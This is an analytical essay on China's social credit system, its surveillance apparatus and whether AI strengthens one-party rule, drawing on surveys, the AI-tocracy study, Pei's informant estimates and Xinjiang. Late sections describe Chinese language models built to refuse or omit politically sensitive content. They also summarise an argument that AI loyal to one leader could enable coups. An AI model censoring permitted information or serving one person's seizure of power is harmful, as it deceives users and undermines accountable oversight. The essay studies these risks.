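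Adam Knight's Leiden doctoral thesis, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), places the same gap between vision and practice in a longer history. Knight traces the wish to run China scientifically back through the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, who brought ideas about feedback and control home from America in 1955, to the Nationalist government before 1949. The Nationalists' planning commission employed up to 33,000 engineers and technicians. This history makes the wish look less peculiar to communists, although the Nationalists had also organised their party on Leninist lines with Soviet help. Knight does not think the technology is neutral, and insists that ideology still matters "above all else". But in his account, local governments and rival departments adapted central plans, which turned out differently in each place.

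In *Chinas Sozialkreditsysteme*, Noesselt (2022) mentions "digital Leninism" as one of the fears the system seems to confirm, but calls it misleading to see social credit purely as an instrument for controlling the population. She sees many state and commercial scoring models that arose as China tried to build a competitive digital economy. This fits the company files and lending records well, but fits Rongcheng's treatment of the letter-writer less well. A system can also serve markets and discipline people at the same time, as Heilmann had said in 2017 when he stressed regulation of business.

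### What people in China think of it

Heilmann wrote that many Chinese had welcomed scoring as technological progress, and surveys support this. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users for *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019). Eighty percent approved of social credit systems, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people were among the most supportive. But most respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, and only 7 percent said they belonged to one run by a local government. Many were therefore probably thinking of commercial apps, which offered benefits such as bicycle rental without a deposit.

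Approval also depends on what people know. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao ran an experiment with 750 students in three Chinese regions for *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). Support fell among students who read that the state could use the system for repression. Reading about its benefits for social order did not raise support, perhaps because students had already heard about them from state media.

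People may also hide what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When they asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Party. They then used a list experiment, in which people see several statements and say only how many they agree with. Only one group's list includes the sensitive statement, so the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it without revealing any individual's answer. By this measure, support fell to between 50 and 70 percent. The question was about the Party, so one cannot simply subtract 30 points from Kostka's figure, but her 1 percent of disapproval is surely too low.

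Other answers suggest unease. In a China Youth Daily poll that Drinhausen and Brussee cite, 83.9 percent of respondents were afraid of landing on a blacklist without knowing it. Good behavior does little to protect someone from a clerical error or an unexplained listing, so this fear differs from the anxiety of Bentham's panopticon, where obedience keeps a prisoner safe. *Between security and convenience* cites a survey of 6,100 Chinese citizens about facial recognition, in which 83 percent wanted more control over their data. This suggests that they had not stopped noticing surveillance.

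Convenience may be a subtler source of loyalty to the state than fear of a bad score, and it seems to explain more of that loyalty. In an interview with Kuo (2026) in *Transcript*, Stockmann and Luo say that residents trust the state most where Alipay is most embedded in daily life. This pattern could also reflect prosperity, since Alipay is strongest in prosperous places, where people have more reason to be content.

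### Did Western fears shape the picture?

Some critics think the myth of the single score reflects the West more than it reflects China. Edward Said used "Orientalism" for the Western habit of describing the East as the opposite of how the West likes to see itself. The political scientist Maximilian Mayer has applied the idea to writing about the Chinese internet, calling it "digital Orientalism". Daum makes much the same criticism about social credit, warning against using China as "a blank slate on which we project hypotheticals". He worries that an imaginary China with an all-seeing algorithm makes milder surveillance at home look harmless. Knight calls Western coverage "far more 'Black Mirror' than the system itself", referring to the British television series about technology gone wrong.

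Brussee thinks the myth inspired the European Commission's proposal to ban social scoring by public authorities, which later became part of the EU's AI Act. He also complains that few people asked why Beijing would want a single score, since officials would learn almost nothing from a number that mixed debts, traffic fines and volunteering.

The charge fits Heilmann poorly in one respect, because in his 2020 essay he is nearly as harsh about American platforms and advertisers, and he finds herd behaviour in Europe too. But the critics have a point when he writes that "from a Chinese point of view" the free individual is a passing luxury of a few rich societies, which attributes the Party's opinion to 1.4 billion people.

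Some of the confusion about the system came from China. Chinese leaders promised that anyone who proved untrustworthy in one matter would face restrictions everywhere. In an August 2026 Caixin column, *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* ("Can 'Credit China' cure every credit problem?"), Liu Xinhai criticised the well-known economist Li Daokui for a video that mixed up public credit records, bank credit reports, court blacklists and platform ratings. Liu warned that people who could not tell them apart would go to the wrong office or fall for swindlers offering to clean their records. It is hard to see how the system can train people to obey in advance if they don't know which part of it is affecting them.

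### What can be said for Heilmann

Heilmann was describing a plan in progress, and he hedged more than his remark about Orwell suggests, saying only that the self-operating system "may come into being". Others read the ambition as he did. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, argues that the system is based on the belief that the right algorithms can engineer good citizens. *From Datafication to Data State* (Cheung and Chen, 2022) describes a goal of evaluating and intervening in every aspect of life that matters to the state, including moral and political ones. These are fair readings of the official language but weaker as forecasts, because the government had several years to build a universal score and instead reined in the cities that tried.

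The blacklists are a better argument for Heilmann's thesis. A regulator can list a company without a trial, and other agencies can then add penalties. The company can appeal or sue, but Daum concedes that Chinese remedies may be unreliable. Even when a court has ruled that a debtor owes money, no law clearly allows the aviation authority to bar him from flying for it, and Chinese lawyers still argue about this. The penalties can also fall on the wrong people, or on trivial offences. Some public schools turned away children whose parents were on the debtor list, and a court in Wuhan barred people from leaving the country over debts of about 600 yuan.

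Officials have also used the lists against dissent. Authorities in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest against compulsory teaching in Mandarin. During the pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance. Daum argues that social credit only enforces existing law, but as he says, this is little reassurance when the law itself restricts speech. Creemers also accepts that the system creates no new offences, but warns that centralising it increases the state's capacity for intrusive control.

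The Party's place in the social credit system supports the "Leninism" in Heilmann's term better than the scoring does. Social credit covers individuals, companies, charities and government offices, but party organisations are exempt. Local rules also put the Party in charge. Leadership by the party committee is the first principle in Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), a regulation for the north-eastern city approved in July 2026.

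Drinhausen and Brussee, Daum, and Heilmann all agree that harsher surveillance exists outside social credit, in the police camera networks and above all in Xinjiang. This supports the claim that the state watches people closely, but relying on it means giving up Heilmann's main example, because police surveillance relies on fear of the police, whom the self-operating system was supposed to make almost unnecessary.

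### The law up to December 2026

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which leads the project, published a draft social credit law in November 2022. Creemers had expected such a law to limit blacklists to serious offences and make it easier to get off them. The draft has stalled, and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as unenacted in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 (*全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*) does not include it among the bills under continued review, due for a first reading or in preparation.

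In March 2025 the central offices of the Party and the State Council jointly issued guidelines for the whole social credit system, including a unified way for people and firms to repair their credit. The NDRC had issued trial rules on credit repair in January 2023, when it said that penalties should not be permanent, according to China Justice Observer's *Rebuild Credit after Discipline?* (2023). Fuller rules took effect on 1 April 2026. Under the text circulated in the Wugang Social Credit System Leading Group Office's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026), people and firms have a right to repair their credit once they have corrected the offence, unless a law or central policy rules it out. Official websites must then stop showing the record, agencies must stop sharing and using it, and the penalties end.

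The central bank added a one-off amnesty. It would stop displaying overdue personal debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan if the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026, according to the People's Bank of China's *Q&As on the Notice of the People’s Bank of China*. In April 2026 the NDRC and other departments also issued a new national catalogue of 13 kinds of information that count as public credit records and a list of 14 permitted penalties, as GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reported. These lists leave cities less room to invent their own categories and penalties.

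The system is still growing for companies. In spring 2026, the State Council announced a national framework for evaluating their credit, partly to help small firms borrow, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). From January 2027, officials will also collect and evaluate the records of participants in public tenders, including the experts who judge the bids, under the National Development and Reform Commission's *招标投标领域信用管理暂行办法* (2026).

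*信用修复没有方便之门* ("There is no easy door to credit repair"), an October 2026 commentary in Economic Daily, stressed that even under the new rules, repair never erases what happened. It changes the label on the record from "unrepaired" to "repaired". Debtors who have paid no longer appear on the public website, but the state keeps their files.

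## Whether AI strengthens one-party rule

In his 2020 essay for the Berlin Policy Journal, Heilmann called AI "a perfect instrument in the hands of a communist party". He thought it could regulate behaviour from one centre without active human participation, and so overcome "the chaotic, self-seeking individual pursuit of happiness". The investor Peter Thiel had called AI "communist", and Heilmann agreed. He also expected that AI would eventually work without a communist party's "deficient human organization", which would make the model easier to export.

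Facial recognition might help the police stop a protest without helping the leadership understand why people were angry, and a foreign government might buy the cameras without acquiring an organization like the Communist Party. So it makes sense to ask separately whether AI suppresses opposition, whether it gives rulers better information, and whether its effects carry over to other countries.

### Facial recognition and protest

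In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global news database and matched them to government contracts by place and date. In 28,023 of these contracts, police forces and other security bodies bought from companies that make facial-recognition software.

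Local governments seem to buy facial recognition software because of unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) had more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought more of the software the next quarter. Their purchases had not risen much before the unrest.

Testing whether the software works is harder. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing prefectures could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects unrest but is outside police control. They used an algorithm to search 18 weather measurements for combinations that predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more facial recognition.

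Where police had bought more facial recognition software, the weather led to fewer extra incidents. If a quarter's weather would normally bring four extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of the software, it would bring about three to a prefecture one standard deviation above the average. The effect of the weather fell by about half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software made no difference. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run places. Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new officers had desk jobs.

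The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, including some for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Heilmann had written of a "tight fit" between the Party and technology. These findings add a mechanism he did not describe, in which police contracts pay for products that companies can then sell to other customers.

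Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition were not random, and a prefecture that bought a lot may have tightened control in other ways as well. Beraja and colleagues checked for several other explanations, such as police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion, but could not check for all of them. The main result is significant only at the 10 percent level in the baseline version, though it reaches the 5 percent level with the full set of controls. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Heilmann expects people to police themselves, but fewer protests do not show that they do, since the police may have found the organisers first.

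### Informants and party cells

The political scientist Minxin Pei, in *The Sentinel State* (2024), describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive. Most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish yearbooks, which sometimes inadvertently reveal how many informants the authorities have and how many people they watch. From these, Pei estimates in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that 9.8 to 15.4 million people, about 1 percent of the population, serve as general informants, mostly without pay. This excludes the more specialised spies whom the police recruit. Two surveillance programmes monitor 7.3 to 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups and former soldiers.

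Most of the informants' work is routine. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that only about 3 percent of what general informants report concerns people such as dissidents or followers of the banned Falun Gong movement. Officials use the rest to learn what is going on in society. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, a rare source on the specialised spies, about 10 percent of them infiltrate gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 percent watch places such as libraries and railway stations, and half pass on what they hear.

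Pei's account supports the "Leninism" in Heilmann's term but weakens the case for "digital". The Party can recruit informants almost anywhere through its cells, and it controls enough jobs and opportunities to hurt the prospects of people who refuse. Party bodies called political-legal committees oversee domestic security at every level of government, which Pei says no Soviet-bloc regime had. Universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees share the work. Around sensitive dates, such as the yearly session of parliament, local authorities may assign five people to watch one person. With all this help, China manages with about 2 million uniformed police. If it had as many secret police per head as East Germany, it would have some 8.5 million.

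Pei acknowledges that technology gives the police new abilities. Police in Shanghai can locate a visitor from Beijing as soon as he turns on his phone, which the East German Stasi could not do. But a target can leave his phone at home or wear a mask, while he cannot know which of his colleagues is an informant.

Pei's numbers show how many people the system uses, but not how much each part contributes. They are also rough, because they depend on what local governments happened to publish. He complains that research on high-tech surveillance mostly lists what governments have bought, since the details of how the surveillance works are secret. This is a fair criticism of *AI-tocracy*, which counts contracts and cannot measure how the police use the software. But the same secrecy makes it hard for Pei to show that labour matters more than technology.

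Both studies could be right, because they cover different tasks, such as picking out strangers in a crowd, which a camera can do, and hearing two colleagues plan a protest, which an informant can do. Human surveillance is also hard to expand. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that another 1 percent of the population turning to protest could overwhelm the system. AI might help by letting fewer officers watch more people, as the fall in police hiring suggests. Pei is sceptical because the equipment needs constant cleaning and upgrading, and the local governments that pay about 85 percent of domestic security costs are short of money.

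### Xinjiang's policing platform

Xinjiang provides the strongest evidence that technology matters. Over about five years, the authorities there built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information about Uyghurs and other minorities and flags behaviour the state considers abnormal. Drinhausen and Lee write in *The CCP in 2021* that such technology contributed to the extralegal detention of more than a million people since 2016. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School cites estimates that up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people were detained. Officials graded detainees by how dangerous their ideas supposedly were, then assigned them to detention, the courts or surveillance.

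The platform depended on Party cadres and other public employees to enter information through apps, and on police and camp guards to detain people. Drinhausen and Lee find that Chinese surveillance in general supports older methods of policing, often with little automation.

*The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, yet police had orders to follow it without question. These errors did the state little harm, since the victims could hardly complain, and arbitrary arrests may even have spread fear more widely.

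Mass detention does not require a data platform like Xinjiang's, since Stalin's police deported whole peoples without computers. The platform did help officials sort millions of people individually and keep track of those they left free. Xinjiang therefore supports Heilmann's claim that data and party organisation are powerful together, but it counts against his forecast that surveillance would leave almost no need for police.

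### Language models in government

Chinese officials have since added large language models to these systems. In August 2025 the State Council launched its "AI+" initiative, which calls for over 70 percent of key areas of the economy and government to use the newest AI devices and agents by 2027. The initiative also requires party leadership throughout. Ryan and colleagues traced the use of such models through procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and their own tests.

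Censorship used to take huge numbers of people. In 2013, Chinese state media revealed that the government had hired more than two million "microblog monitors" to report on online posts, according to *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy. AI now does much of the censoring, deleting banned material within seconds, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship software to smaller companies. Yet more than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting and supplying human censors in 2025. In a sample of about 100 job advertisements, Ryan and colleagues found employers asking for "political acumen" and most often offering 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Human reviewers deal with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is sensitive, and their decisions help train the software.

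A 2025 Chinese national standard builds censorship into AI models. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden test questions and fewer than 5 percent of permitted ones. The questions classed as unsafe include how to plan a peaceful demonstration. Chinese regulators call this "AI safety". ASPI researchers argue in *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025) that the term should cover protection from governments.

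In the justice system, AI puts pressure on officials as well as defendants. The Supreme People's Court has said AI may only assist judges. But prosecutors in Shanghai use a model that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case the model recommends prosecuting, or to ask for probation where it recommends prison, must explain why and submit an approval form. This is a clearer example of technology reinforcing hierarchy than any in Heilmann's 2018 article, because subordinates can no longer depart from the recommendation without reporting it.

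Police and local governments have adopted language models too. In February 2025 Hangzhou added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its "city brain", a platform that pools data from across the city. A county police force in Gansu said its system could analyse suspects' movements, and the prison administration in Fujian uses DeepSeek to profile inmates. Much of this evidence comes from vendors and officials, who have good reason to exaggerate what their own systems can do. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI in city brains is still at an early stage, and that the new threats in the justice system are "of a greater degree, not type".

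### What rulers learn from AI

A government can be good at catching opponents and still misjudge its people. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI may make such misjudgements worse. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that he wanted to rebut the historian Yuval Harari, whose view of AI and authoritarian rule was much like Heilmann's.

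The three political scientists accept that AI can tell rulers what people like without the risks of elections or open debate. But AI learns from data, which censorship and fear distort in a dictatorship. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people who lose out can protest and sometimes get them changed. In a dictatorship, the leaders may never notice the bias. AI can then harm such regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", according to a line from the article quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*.

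In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 400 are angry about a new policy. All 600 contented people post about it, but only 100 of the angry ones dare to. Software that analyses the posts will find 14 percent of them angry, although 40 percent of the town is. Collecting more posts of the same kind will not correct this error. If the leadership takes the result for approval and presses on, more people may become angry while fewer dare to post, lowering the measured share of anger further.

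A list experiment by Carter, Carter and Schick on support for the Party suggested that Chinese people hide their views. The protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 also surprised the leadership, despite years of investment in surveillance. But Pei told Cheung that this was partly because the protests happened on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. His explanation points to too much centralisation rather than bad data.

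The argument works best for opinions that people state. The authorities also have data on where people go, what they buy and whom they know, and Bequelin thinks they can infer preferences that people never express in public. Censors can also study the posts they delete. But accurate findings still have to reach the leadership, and *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper with a formal model of dictatorship, gives a reason to doubt that they will. In its model, repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then values loyalty over competence and ends up in an "informational bubble". An accurate algorithm is of little use to him if the official who presents its results cares more about pleasing him than about reporting them accurately.

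Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China’s Authoritarian Governance*, calls the Party's digital strategy "broad and incoherent". Developing AI became a slogan that officials could interpret in many ways, and local governments competed to look advanced. Guangzhou, for example, used facial recognition to cut business registration from three days to ten minutes. Zeng still concludes that digital technology has strengthened state control, and like Heilmann he thinks AI might one day revive central planning. But he doubts that surveillance alone can keep the Party in power. If AI puts many people out of work, it could undermine the stability that AI policing protects.

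Incoherence and bad information weaken a government's ability to govern more than its ability to repress. Leaders need to know what people want and what is going wrong to run an economy or a health service, but they need much less information to frighten people, as the errors of the Xinjiang platform showed. Farrell and colleagues still consider misinformed dictators a threat, and warn in their subtitle that AI makes dictators "more dangerous".

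### What foreign buyers get

Heilmann gave no source for his claim that at least 18 countries had deployed Chinese surveillance technology, and the number was probably too low. Steven Feldstein's 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of it. But Beraja and colleagues found only 176 export deals for 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, so at most about 2 percent of the firms had a known foreign sale.

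The number of countries that buy Chinese surveillance technology is a poor guide to how they use it. A city that uses Chinese cameras to manage traffic counts the same as a government that uses them to hunt dissidents. Pei thinks foreign autocracies will see more of what people do in public but will not achieve the same social control, because "they cannot import the CCP". Without the Party's hold over society, they are unlikely to recruit a vast network of mostly volunteer informants. Bequelin also finds it fanciful that other countries could copy the Chinese model, because it relies on an unusually capable state with a very long bureaucratic history.

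Language models fit Heilmann's forecast better, because they can apply the Party's taboos abroad without involving party officials. Ryan and colleagues showed Chinese models photographs of subjects like the Tiananmen and Hong Kong protests, and the models often refused to describe them or left out sensitive details. Some refused even when the researchers accessed them through American providers, which suggests that the censorship is in the model itself. But OpenAI's ChatGPT also moderated some answers, and the DeepSeek model may simply have failed to recognise the images.

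Ryan calls this kind of distortion "informational gaslighting", a phrase also used in the title of his CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). A developer in Nairobi who builds an app on a Chinese model might unknowingly pass on Beijing's omissions. That is a political export, but a much smaller one than a social order, because it affects what people read without changing whom they must obey, and the developer can switch to another model.

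China is also developing language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor speakers of these languages in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. This extends the Chinese state's reach without giving the host governments anything.

### Does a ruler still need loyal people?

Heilmann's prediction that AI could replace the Party's human organisation resembles an argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue there that anyone seizing power has so far needed other people, who can refuse to cooperate, but that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials while staying loyal to a single leader. They see this danger in established democracies too. Bequelin thinks the difference between Chinese and American surveillance is increasingly "one of proportion rather than kind". Heilmann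 also warned about American platforms, but he thought a communist party was especially well placed to use AI.

This prospect is awkward for a Leninist party because if AI could do the work of its cadres, the leader would no longer need the Party either. The result would be personal rule, a possibility Heilmann does not discuss.

In China so far, AI has changed what people do for the state more than it has replaced them. Police departments hire more desk officers, censors train software and cadres enter data into apps. Ryan and colleagues expect the need for human censors to shrink, and language models have improved quickly since the 2025 job advertisements, so they may already be better at detecting satire. But someone with authority still has to decide what the Party wants in a given week and update the model's instructions. A ruler who replaced his informants with AI would also have to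 trust the engineers who build and run it. They would be far fewer than the millions of informants Pei describes, but each could do the ruler much more harm.
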